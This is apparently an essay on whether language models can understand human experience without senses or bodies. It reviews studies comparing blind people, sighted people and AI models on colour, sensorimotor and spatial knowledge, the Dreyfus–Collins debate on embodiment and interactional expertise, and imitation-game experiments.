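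Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Anyone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not that it has a red breast. The blind participants' mistakes fit this account. Half of them said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When participants were asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had a different shape from the other two, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. In one case, inference worked better than eyesight. Sharks have scales that are too fine to see easily, and 55% of blind participants said that sharks have scales, while 75% of sighted participants said that they have skin.

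Another possible explanation for the poor result on colour is that sighted people seldom mention the colours of animals, even though they are easy to state. They have little reason to tell one another that sheep are white. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence for this, but in a published reply, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) analysed collections of text and argued that sighted people's language is of little help in learning the typical colours of animals. This matters for language models because their training data consist largely of what sighted people thought worth writing down.

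A second experiment tested both knowledge of facts about colour and understanding of it. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 people blind from birth with 19 sighted people. Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* that only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for a banana, while practically all the sighted ones did. But both groups rated two lemons or two stop signs as likely to be the same colour, and two cars as less likely. They gave the same pattern of answers about objects on an imaginary island, such as a green gem used for power, which none of them could have seen. When asked why things have the colours they do, both groups said that natural processes colour plants, that convention or visibility explains stop signs, and that the colours of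 many other manufactured things are a matter of taste.

Real blind people understand colour better than Locke's blind man did. They may not know what colour a banana is, but they know what sort of property colour is, what it is for and when to expect it to vary. They know least about arbitrary details, which nobody can infer and few people mention.

### Knowing what someone else can see

An adviser needs to know about people rather than elephants and bananas. *Intuitive Theory of Vision in Congenitally Blind and Sighted Adults* (Wang, Musz and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to this by testing what 20 blind and 40 sighted adults understand about other people's vision. Participants listened to short stories in which one person glances or stares at another from beside them, across the street or the far end of the block. They then rated how likely the observer was to notice various features,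 from a T-shirt to a mole the size of a pea. The blind participants therefore had to judge an experience they don't have themselves.

Both groups knew that people see things better when they are close, when they are large and when there is time to look. Wang and colleagues fitted the ratings with a formula in which

visibility = c × distance^a × size^b,

multiplied by a further factor for staring or glancing. The numbers c, a and b come from the participants' answers. In every group a was negative, so visibility falls with distance. It was −0.12 for the blind participants and −0.36 and −0.26 for two groups of sighted ones. On these figures, doubling the distance lowers visibility by about 8% for the blind group, and by 22% and 16% for the sighted groups. The blind participants also gave higher ratings overall, which suggests that they somewhat overestimated what other people can see.

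The difference is one of degree, as Wang and colleagues had predicted. People say that something is "far away" much more often than they give its distance in metres, so language conveys the direction of an effect better than its size. If the same is true of fatigue, a learner who knows it only from what people say should know that a fourth night shift is more tiring than a first, but may be unsure by how much.

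Blind people are an imperfect comparison for a language model because they have four other senses. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* describes an experiment in which blind and sighted people acted out words without speaking. Blind people produced gestures less often than sighted people for animals and for things too big to handle, but just as often for things they could pick up. They had learned about these objects through touch, which a model trained on text lacks.

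In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and a text-only version of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to estimate how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers. In each pair, having many colours helps one object do its job but is irrelevant or distracting in the other. Both groups and GPT-4 gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. Individual sighted people's estimates correlated on average at 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and blind people's at 0.59. GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of either blind or sighted participants.

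A finer comparison used the difference within each pair. GPT-4 agreed with blind people (0.6) but not reliably with sighted people (0.23). Despite the agreement with blind people, Hauptman and colleagues think that the two learn from language in partly different ways. The explanations given for the answers also suggest this. A blind participant reasoned that a manual would need a single colour to be easy to find among other booklets, while GPT-4 began its explanation with "Most I've seen". A model that learned to explain itself from sighted people's writing will sometimes cite experiences that it hasn't had, so its explanations are poor evidence of how it reached an answer.

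### How to compare a model with people

Most research on models uses ratings of single words, which psychologists collect from people to study how they understand words. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated about 40,000 English words for how strongly they experience what each word refers to through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body, and through actions of the hand, foot, mouth, torso or head. These are called sensorimotor features. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated 5,553 words for other features, such as how pleasant or exciting they are.

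Researchers give a model the same instructions as people, average its answers over several runs, and check whether it puts the words in the same order. In an example with invented figures, people and a model rate five words for smell on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Word | People's rating | Model's rating | People's rank | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 4.6 | 4.0 | 1 | 2 |
| rose | 4.4 | 4.8 | 2 | 1 |
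| soap | 3.9 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| hammer | 0.6 | 1.5 | 4 | 5 |
| justice | 0.1 | 2.0 | 5 | 4 |

The ranks differ by one place for four of the words and agree for soap. If d is the difference in rank for each word and n is the number of words, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8.

The model scores high even though it rates justice as having a smell, because the measure uses only the order of the words. An absurd rating barely lowers the score if the word still ranks near the bottom. But most words have almost no taste or smell, and putting them in the wrong order can lower a model's score even when people's own ratings of them differ only slightly.

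A second measure compares words on several features at once. Pasta and roses both have a smell, but pasta is more like noodles because the two also look and taste alike. Researchers treat each word's ratings as the coordinates of a point, calculate the distance between every pair of words, and correlate the model's distances with people's. The correlation shows how closely the model's similarities across the whole set of words match people's.

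### Where models agree with people

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) applied both measures to about 4,442 words and four early models: GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, trained on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, trained on text and images. When asked how strongly they experienced a word through the senses, the models kept replying that they had no biological body, so the researchers asked about the experience of "human beings" instead.

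Text alone was almost enough for the models to match people's ratings of pleasantness. GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with people's at 0.90, and GPT-4's at 0.93. Agreement was weaker for the senses and generally weakest for movement. Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agreed with an individual person as well as another individual did, which is a fairer standard because people disagree among themselves. They found no evidence that GPT-4 fell short of this standard on any of the seven non-sensorimotor features. GPT-4 also met it on four of the six senses and two of the five kinds of movement. GPT-3.5 met it on four of the seven non-sensorimotor features and on none of the senses or kinds of movement.

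The paper's title thus understates how well GPT-4 did. However, the human standard for each sense came from only 105 pairs of people, so the comparison could have missed a modest shortfall. When Xu and colleagues compared whole arrangements of words, the two OpenAI models did only about 0.02 worse on the senses than on non-sensorimotor features, but about 0.21 worse on movement. The Google models did more than 0.2 worse on both.

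Raja Marjieh and colleagues got a more favourable result with a different task in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024). They asked GPT models how similar pairs of stimuli were in pitch, loudness, colour, taste, timbre and consonant sounds. The models' answers correlated with people's in all six domains. The answers also reproduced the colour wheel, in which red lies next to orange and far from green, and the spiral of musical notes, in which notes an octave apart lie close together.

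The two results are compatible. People have written a great deal about which colours go together and which notes sound alike, and the relations among words can reflect these similarities, but hardly anyone has written down how much they use their torso in experiencing a flower. Xu and colleagues give this as one explanation for the weakness on movement. Their other explanation is that concepts of movement depend more on having a body than concepts such as colour do, and they cite evidence that damage to the brain's motor areas impairs people's processing of action words.

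These models are now several generations old. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave a similar rating task to 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 features, among them colour, touch, taste and smell, bodily movement, emotion and morality. The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.76. Because people disagree with one another, the highest correlation one could expect was about 0.89. Larger models did better. Although a gap remains, it is hard to call a model with that score ignorant of the senses.

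### Do pictures help?

If missing senses caused the gap, adding one should narrow it. Xu and colleagues tested this by measuring how closely each feature is tied to sight in people's ratings. The tie is strong for how easily people can imagine a thing (0.69), for example, and almost absent for torso movement (0.02). GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on features closely tied to sight, and the strength of that tie accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26%. Agreement with people's ratings also improved for touch, much as a person who sees a brick can guess how it would feel.

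But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the cause because the companies disclose too little about training. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, made a cleaner comparison using pairs of open models, where developers had built the second model by training the first on images. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining the scene, such as whether frying fish is louder than steaming it, or whether your elbows are above or below your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back.

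People got 86% of the questions right, and the best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, got 69%. In the four matched pairs of models that answered the questions, image training raised the score by an average of 2.32 percentage points. Models did worse on questions about sight than on those about the other senses. A small text-only model, Llama 3.2 3B, got 71% on hearing, touch, taste and smell, and 38% on sight, where guessing would give 25%.

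The models did worst on sight, the one sense that some of them had, but the visual questions were of a different kind. Many required rotating or folding an imagined shape, such as turning the figure 7 by 45 degrees and saying which way it opens. The taste questions were mostly factual, such as which of four foods is least bitter. The low scores on sight therefore reflect weak spatial reasoning at least as much as a lack of visual knowledge. Marjieh and colleagues likewise found that training on images gave GPT-4 no particular advantage on visual judgements.

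Training models on robot action might supply what pictures leave out. Xu and colleagues see promise in models such as RT-2, a Google system that learned to turn images and instructions into robot movements. None of the comparisons described here included a model trained on robot action. It is still uncertain whether practice with a mechanical arm would improve a model's ratings for "grasp", let alone its understanding of what it is like for a nurse to lift patients all night.

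### Using a sweater as a pillow, and saying "that one"

Knowing an object includes knowing what one could do with it, even if nobody ever has. In 2000 the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson tested this with a story about a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with leaves or, in another version, with water. People see at once that leaves would work and water wouldn't. They found that the text-based method of the time, which compared words by the passages they occurred in, did not distinguish between the two versions.

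Cameron Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment with neural language models in 2022. Only GPT-3 was sensitive to the difference, and its scores accounted for about a third of the effect on people's judgements. They concluded that people draw on something beyond the statistics of language. That may be right, but GPT-3 was also the largest model they tried and is now very old, so the result is better evidence about the models of 2022 than about what can be learned from text.

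A newer test concerns "this" and "that", which children learn to use for near and far things at age two or three. In *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026) described two people at opposite ends of a long table with three plates of fruit, one near each person and one in the middle. One of them says "Eat that plate of fruit", someone does, and the participant is asked which plates are left. The researchers varied whether the speaker said "this" or "that" and whose point of view the participant took. They tested 160 English and 160 Chinese speakers, along with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 Max.

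English speakers reliably distinguished near from far when they were the one speaking. When the other person spoke, roughly a third kept answering from their own side of the table. Chinese speakers switched sides easily but split about evenly over which plate "that" meant. Almost nobody in either group answered that all three plates were left, since someone had just eaten one, but the models often gave that answer. Gemini did so in 36% to 58% of its English replies, depending on the condition, and Qwen in at least 76%. GPT-5.1 came close to people in one condition. When it was the speaker and said "this", 72% of its English replies matched the most common human answer, which 76.5% of people gave. The models also showed little of the difference between English and Chinese speakers.

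Wang and colleagues conclude that the models do not understand the contrast between near and far, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The researchers told the models to reply in the form "The answer is: 1, 2, 3, 4", which may have nudged them towards listing everything. They asked only 80 questions in each language, and only a quarter of those used "this" or "that" without a pronoun. When the speaker said "that plate of yours" instead, Claude gave the usual human answer 80% of the time in one condition, up from 34%. Newer generations of the GPT, Claude and Gemini models have also come out since.

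Even so, this failure has more to do with people than a mistake about hippos does. To understand "that one", a listener must work out where the speaker is and what is within the speaker's reach. People do this by looking, and they rarely write the answer down. A camera would help a model see the actual table, but the model would still have to learn how the habits of English and Chinese speakers differ by watching or reading many conversations.

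### Missing senses, missing facts or small models

A model may do badly because it has no senses, because people seldom write the relevant facts down, or because it is too small to make good use of the facts it has read. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, ran an experiment that helps to separate these competing explanations. They further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's ratings of English words. This raised the correlation between its arrangement of 1,572 test words and people's from 0.19 to 0.72.

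The model had received more information from people, in the form of numbers, but no new sense. The improvement also extended beyond the ratings used in training. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58. The Dutch data covered only the senses, yet agreement on movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35. The original model gave the word "shouter" roughly equal ratings on every dimension, while the model trained on English ratings rated it high for hearing and the mouth.

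Two facts limit what this result shows. People with bodies produced the ratings, so the improvement still depended on human senses. When Wu and colleagues gave the model similar information as questions and answers, its ratings barely improved. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning how people use a rating scale rather than from learning about smells and movements. If so, an assistant that could rate "exhausted" perfectly might be no better at talking about exhaustion.

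Model size also matters. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, increasing the text-only model Qwen2 from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters raised its score from 49% to 62%. Adding images to the larger model raised the score by less than two points. GPT-4o-mini can process images, yet before its extra training its ratings for sight were unrelated to people's (−0.08), while the older GPT-4 had agreed with individual people about sight at least as well as people agreed with one another. The ability to process images evidently does not guarantee that a model will answer questions about vision well.

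Together, the experiments suggest that missing facts and small model size explain more of the gap in knowledge than missing senses do, at least for knowledge that a questionnaire can measure. Blind people have trouble with animal colours and models have trouble with movement, as one would expect if people leave the obvious unsaid. Missing senses may still explain some of the remaining gap. The senses constantly convey exact degrees, which language conveys poorly, as the experiment on visibility suggests. Ratings also cannot show whether a person or model knows what it is like to smell coffee.

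### What comes to mind unasked

A model can answer correctly when asked about something directly and still not use that information unprompted. Chlapanis and colleagues found this with an open-ended task. They gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. Asked about "art", a person might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into four groups: senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and word association. They then checked whether models drew on each group for the same words as people did.

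No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, against a ceiling of about 0.97. In a second experiment with different words, the best correlation was 0.33, against a ceiling of 0.91. The models produced too many word associations and too few emotions and inner states. They resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better. Yet the same models rated words for emotion and touch fairly well when asked to. Chlapanis and colleagues also found patterns of activity inside some of Google's open Gemma models that tracked these kinds of property. Strengthening a pattern made the model list more properties of that kind.

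In an earlier study that Kim, Elli and Bedny describe, blind participants who could report that bananas are yellow were still less likely than sighted people to consider colour when judging how similar objects were. The colour did not come to mind for them as it does for someone who sees it every time.

This result bears more directly on advice than those about fur or folded rectangles, because the models left out feelings in particular. Their different lists need not be a sign of ignorance, since a person asked about art can recall a concert and a model has no concert to recall. But the omission still matters, because what an adviser thinks of unprompted determines what it asks about. A message that reads "I'm exhausted" falls somewhere between the two tasks, because it mentions a feeling but leaves the reader to work out which of its many connections to follow. A model that can say, when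 asked, that exhaustion affects people's moods and marriages may still reply to the nurse with a list of tips for better sleep.

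## Whether understanding people requires sharing their way of life

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that no computer could work out which facts about a person matter for understanding what they say. He argued this in "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent" (1967) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), and defended it until he died in 2017. Suppose a nurse writes "I'm exhausted." She has just finished a shift, it is Thursday, her kettle is white and her landlord has a cold. A friend sees at once which of these facts to ignore, without going through them one by one. Dreyfus argued, roughly, that programmers could not write rules for this, because they would need more rules to determine when each rule applied.

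1. Understanding a human situation means seeing what matters in it.
2. What matters to people depends on their bodies, their needs and the skills they pick up by living with others.
3. Only a being with a similar body, needs and skills can see what matters to people.
4. A computer has none of these, so it cannot understand human situations.

Chairs were one of Dreyfus's examples. A throne and a dentist's chair look different, but people sit on both, and they sit because their knees bend in a certain direction and because they get tired. In a 2007 paper on the failures of AI research, he wrote that a machine would need a model of a body very much like ours, with our needs, desires, pleasures, pains and ways of moving. He doubted that anyone could build such a model.

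Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who had turned against much of his field, was willing to call a machine intelligent. But in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that human intelligence grows out of the problems that come with a human body and childhood, such as being helpless and depending on others. A machine not raised as a human being would never face those problems, so it would remain alien to human concerns however intelligent it became.

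Ludwig Wittgenstein had made a related point in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Words have their use within a form of life, his term for the shared activities and reactions of a community. A lion's form of life contains no chairs, wages or night shifts, and it presumably includes much that we have no words for.

Dreyfus's objection that rules need further rules does not apply to today's models, which do not follow hand-written rules. But he also argued that a neural network learns from examples, which can be extended in many ways, and he expected it to extend them as people do only if it shared their bodies and needs. This is hard to believe as a general claim now that models converse sensibly about almost anything. It seems more plausible as a claim about what models notice unprompted, since the models Chlapanis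 and colleagues tested left out feelings that they could rate well enough when asked.

### A lion cub in a human family

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, accepted that bodies shape languages but rejected Dreyfus's conclusion. In a 1996 review of Dreyfus's book, which *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) quotes at length, he argued that a language developed by lions would have no word for chairs, because lions in general do not sit on them. But a lion cub that could converse and grew up among people would learn to recognise chairs as it learned to speak, even with a lion's legs, because everyone around it sat down and talked about doing so. A talking lion from the savannah would baffle us because it lives mostly among others with the bodies and interests of lions.

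Collins (2004) argues in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* that the bodies of a whole community shape its language, but that one member can learn the language through talk alone. If he is right, Dreyfus's third premise is true of communities but not of individuals.

Collins uses the term interactional expertise for the fluency in the language of a practice that a person gains by talking with practitioners, without practising it. This expertise includes the ability to make sound judgements about the practice, which a person cannot get by memorising facts, but not the ability to do it, since nobody learns to ride a bicycle by discussing it. Collins and Evans also propose the strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that someone who has learned purely by talking could in principle do as well as a full practitioner in any test that involves language alone.

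Much ordinary work seems to depend on people understanding practices they don't take part in. In the physics of gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space, each specialist masters one or two practical skills and coordinates with the rest by talking. Collins (2016) observes in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* that the project's managers choose between technologies without building any of them. A fluent outsider lacks only the one or two skills that distinguish each specialist from the next. Collins (2020) adds in *Interactional Imogen* that the idea of a germ makes sense only in a society where surgeons scrub their hands, but people who have never scrubbed for an operation understand it perfectly well.

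Collins argues that if Dreyfus were right, nobody could coach a sport well without having played it at the highest level, and he reports that Dreyfus was willing to say so. This is Collins's side of a long dispute, and the philosopher Evan Selinger, who defended Dreyfus, published a reply in 2008 complaining that Collins had described Dreyfus's critique of AI incorrectly.

The language of a practice also needs practitioners to sustain it. Collins and Evans suggest that the language of tennis would wither or become distorted among people who never met a player. If so, that is a reason to worry about training models largely on text that other models have produced.

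### Madeleine, and three meanings of "body"

The AI researcher Douglas Lenat argued that a computer could learn a language without an ordinary working body, since a woman called Madeleine had done so. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described her in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). She had been blind and severely disabled from birth and could not do simple tasks with her hands, but she had become completely fluent, largely through conversation with the people who looked after her.

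Selinger and Dreyfus replied that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back, and that she could feel it move. In *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), Collins conceded that her case showed less about the irrelevance of the body than he had supposed, but he still considered the body that Selinger's argument requires a "vestigial thing". He would rather find out whether, and how far, a person's ability to join in a community's talk declines as the body becomes more minimal. Dreyfus agreed that both men had a point, but held that full understanding still takes bodily engagement with the world.

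Madeleine's case is weak evidence for either side, because Sacks was mainly interested in her hands, which she learned to use at sixty, and Collins and Evans admit that his account is unreliable on how much she understood.

By 2020 Collins had come to think that the dispute conflated three kinds of body. The *individual body* is a particular person's body, with its abilities and limits. The *species body* is the typical body of a kind of animal, which over evolutionary time has shaped the kind of brain its members inherit. The *generalised body* is the basic equipment that people share with other animals, such as senses, a feeling for up and down, and movement.

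Like the imaginary lion cub, cats and dogs grow up in human families, but none has learned to hold a conversation. Chimpanzees raised among people have learned to do so only a little. All these animals have generalised bodies and human company, so Collins concludes that they lack the right kind of brain. Human brains evolved along with speech, upright walking, nimble hands and a rich social life. Madeleine inherited such a brain despite her untypical individual body, but a computer does not inherit one. Collins therefore withdrew his unqualified support for Lenat, though he left open whether engineers could build an equivalent of the human brain by other means. If they did, it might learn any human culture through talk alone, unless it also needed a generalised body. Nobody who believes it would need one has said how much of that body could be removed before understanding failed.

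Language models have since provided part of the answer. In 2016 Collins called fluent speech by computers "a distant dream". In 2020 he still thought they could not tell what "it" refers to in a sentence like "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too big". Current models handle such sentences easily, and they have neither an evolved species body nor a generalised one. Dogs show that immersion works only on a suitable learner, but evolution is evidently not the only way to make one. A follower of Dreyfus can reasonably answer that fluency is not understanding, but then needs some test of understanding other than conversation, which is the test Collins has always used.

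### How an imitation game works

Turing adapted his test from a parlour game in which a man and a woman pretend to be each other. Collins and his colleagues turned the test back into a game for people only. A judge who belongs to some group types questions to two hidden people, one who also belongs to the group and one who pretends to. The judge makes up the questions, usually six to eight, and reads both answers to each, then names the pretender, gives reasons, and says how confident the choice is. The researchers then swap the groups. If blind people can pass as sighted but sighted people cannot pass as blind, the likely reason is that blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, while few sighted people hear blind people talk that much.

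The Cardiff team began in 2004 with experiments on colour blindness and perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it. Colour-blind people should be able to pass as colour perceivers because they live among them, while people without perfect pitch should be identified because they seldom spend much time with those who have it. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) reports that judges could not distinguish people well versed in a group's talk from its full members, but could pick out people who were not well versed. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes the researchers on the best known of these experiments, in which colour-blind people were indistinguishable from colour perceivers.

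In 2007 the team moved on to people who had been blind from a very early age. Collins and Evans say they did not really believe the strong hypothesis and wanted to find where it failed, but to their surprise they found no such point. Sighted judges had great difficulty telling a blind pretender from a sighted person, even with questions such as how far over the line a tennis ball must land for the umpire to be sure it is out. Sighted people who pretended to be blind did much worse.

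A game of this kind is only as thorough as the judge's questions. Some blind people do not know what colour a banana is, so a judge who asked about fruit might have done better than one who asked about tennis. The questions also prompt the pretender, so passing shows that someone can say the right thing on a subject once another person has raised it.

### A sociologist among the physicists

Collins also took the test. He had followed gravitational-wave physicists since 1972 and, from the mid-1990s, went to nearly all their meetings for about ten years. He could not do their calculations or help build their apparatus. *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports that a physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and a second physicist answered. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, without names, and tried to identify the real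 physicist. Seven could not tell, and two chose Collins.

Later accounts differ over these figures. The blog post *Scientific Expert or Not. Does it matter?* reports that seven of the nine picked Collins, which would mean that he seemed more like a physicist than the physicist did. UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006), written the same week that the journal *Nature* ran its item on the experiment, reports that seven were unsure, as Collins does.

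The result is striking but narrow. All nine judges read the same two sets of answers, so the test compared one impostor with one physicist. The rules excluded mathematical questions, and the organisers edited the answers to remove stylistic giveaways. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* objected that mathematics is central to the work, and that a physicist from another field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who had learned to talk like a specialist.

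Collins ran a larger version in 2015 that bears on this objection. He answered eight new questions, as did physicists in the field, astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and social scientists who knew his work. Markers scored each answer from one to four, for a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Average mark from specialists in the field | Average mark from ordinary social scientists |
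|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Other physicists in the department | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 19 |

The other physicists did only slightly better than the social scientists, which suggests that general training in physics can't replace years of talking with specialists in the field. They might still have refereed a paper better than Collins, since answering questions and finding mistakes are different skills. Apart from Collins, each group also had only two or three people.

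The right-hand column is more useful for thinking about AI. The social scientists gave everybody about the same mark, because confident answers all sound alike to an outsider. Nurses who work nights would therefore have to mark a model's answers about night shifts, since approval from people who have never worked nights is weak evidence that the model understands them.

Collins's knowledge had also gone out of date. He thought the physicists were wrong about one reason for building a detector underground because he had in mind the answer accepted ten years earlier, which was the gravitational pull of moving air on the mirrors. Specialists had since decided that air mattered little and that the real problem was tiny ripples in the ground. A language model's knowledge can similarly go out of date once its training data end. The model can search for newer papers, just as Collins could have corrected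 his mistake with a short conversation, but someone first has to suspect that there is something to look up.

### Crossing the road

In the most carefully measured of these experiments, *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) asked eight blind and eight sighted people to imagine crossing a road at traffic lights and to say aloud what they would notice and decide. Each did this once as themselves and once while pretending to belong to the other group, which produced 32 descriptions. Judges then read or listened to the descriptions one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. The judges were 46 blind people, 136 sighted people who had little contact with blind people, and 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around.

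The researchers scored the judges with a measure called d′. If H is the share of genuine descriptions that a judge accepts as genuine, and F is the share of fake ones that the judge also accepts, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A judge who guesses scores 0. One who accepts 68% of the genuine descriptions and 32% of the fakes scores about 0.94.

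| Judges | Spotting sighted people who pretend to be blind | Spotting blind people who pretend to be sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Mobility specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Other sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Blind judges were the best at catching sighted pretenders, as Collins would expect. One blind participant wanted the cars in the nearest lane to be going straight on, because they would then shield against cars turning across the crossing. A sighted participant pretending to be blind mentioned traffic noise, a cane and the signal's beeping, which anyone might think of after a minute at a crossing.

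The other half of the experiment fits less well. Arsal and colleagues had predicted that sighted judges would do no better than chance at catching blind pretenders, but the judges scored 0.67, clearly above chance. The pretenders still had something to learn after a lifetime among sighted people, even though most of them had a little vision. The specialists, whose work immerses them in blind people's lives, scored higher than other sighted judges at catching sighted pretenders, but the difference could have been due to chance.

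The judges may have relied partly on length, since blind people's descriptions averaged 338 words and the imitations averaged 184. The judges also couldn't ask questions. Even so, the sighted students struggled mostly because they didn't know things that blind people know and can put into words. A model that has read what blind people write about crossing roads starts with more of this knowledge than the students, who had seldom heard any of it.

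Who hears whose talk often depends on power. Collins cites the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who held that black servants had to know their white employers' world as well as their own, while the employers did not need to know the servants' world. A model learns from the writing of far more kinds of people than any one person meets, but this still leaves out those who write little.

### What experts tell each other

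Language models learn mostly from writing, while the physicists Collins studied learned mostly from talk. Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that this difference is serious because new knowledge begins in conversation within small groups and reaches print late, if ever.

Their main example is how physicists decide what to ignore. In 2014 Collins sent several of them a paper by a physics professor who claimed that the usual design of gravitational-wave detector could not work. They agreed that it looked professional but chose not to study it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal and recognised a familiar kind of crank paper. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field whose colleagues had stopped believing him, published a paper that would have been sensational if true. Collins asked around and found that nobody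 else had read it. Nearly twenty years later the paper still passed the automatic screening of a large physics archive.

Collins had begun to lose this sort of knowledge. When physicists detected the first gravitational wave in 2015, he went through 104 of their emails, written by 45 people, only 20 of whom he roughly knew. He could follow the physics but often couldn't tell how seriously to take a remark, because he didn't know who was making it or why.

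Collins and Thorne used the Monty Hall problem to show that models depend on what people have already written. One of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. A contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat. The contestant should switch to box B, because the car is in A only a third of the time and in B the other two thirds. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version with glass doors, and it still recommended switching, although anybody could have seen the car. About a year later, models got this right. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had discussed the puzzle online or because developers had corrected the answer by hand.

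They then needed a puzzle that nobody had discussed. In April 2025 they asked 20 models whether the contestant should switch if the game took place among the few survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 answered yes, because switching improves the chance of winning the car. Ten people considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car. If it is, the contestant should keep box A, which has a two-thirds chance of holding a goat, or ask for the goat in box C.

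The comparison was not quite fair. The researchers explained the original puzzle and its solution to people before asking them about the apocalypse, which is a strong hint that the apocalypse is what matters. They do not report giving the models this introduction. They also left out four of the 14 human replies, including two that said only yes or no, from people who may not have thought about goats. The models they tested are now old.

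Collins and Thorne predict that models will solve the puzzle once people have written about it, so a better score today would not show whether their explanation is right or models have simply become better at reasoning. Only a steady supply of new puzzles could separate the two explanations. Some of their own evidence favours the second, simpler one. When Collins tried a version in which the doors stayed opaque but the goats soiled the floor on their way in, ChatGPT handled it perfectly, a result that Collins and Thorne call a puzzle.

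Collins and Thorne's broader claim, that models fail as soon as a question goes beyond what people have written, is now false as stated. AI systems have proved mathematical conjectures that nobody had proved before, so they can't have found those proofs by reading. Collins and Thorne do exempt fields whose methods are so settled that research consists of solving set puzzles. Mathematics may or may not be such a field, but looking after a tired nurse certainly isn't, and these proofs don't refute their argument about unwritten knowledge.

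The argument now applies more narrowly, because models learn from recorded speech as well as writing. But most recorded speech is meant for an audience, unlike the physicists' judgements of one another. Collins and Thorne imagine placing a model among gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their talk as Collins did, though they think it would also need something like a general apprenticeship in physics. So the obstacle they describe is mainly the lack of access to such conversations, more than the lack of a body.

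### What people say, and what they leave unsaid

Some everyday knowledge about people is never written down. Nurses on a ward know which consultant to telephone at night, which manager means it when she says that overtime is voluntary, and who says "I'm exhausted" every evening and who has never said it before. They tell new colleagues some of this over coffee. A model that has read every nursing textbook lacks this knowledge, and so does an experienced nurse from another hospital, though she will pick it up in a few weeks. An AI assistant could learn some of it if the nurses talked to it, but that leaves open whether they should.

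People can be more candid in writing than in speech about private subjects, though physicists talk more freely about their work than they write about it. People write anonymously about debt, or about resenting a parent they are nursing, when they would not mention it to a friend. On such subjects a model may have read more frank testimony than most people ever hear.

Some things go unsaid everywhere. Collins reasons that if talk alone can convey a practice, many young people should understand the horror of war at the front from those who have been there. He suggests that they often don't because soldiers are reluctant to talk about the worst of it to anyone who wasn't there, and because much of the public language of war is propaganda. He calls this an absolute barrier, since nobody can learn from talk that doesn't exist. Weizenbaum described a gentler silence, in which he and his wife would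 sometimes stand over their small children's beds as they slept and understand each other without a word. People who have done the same know roughly what he meant, and Dreyfus's demand for a shared life is most plausible in cases like this.

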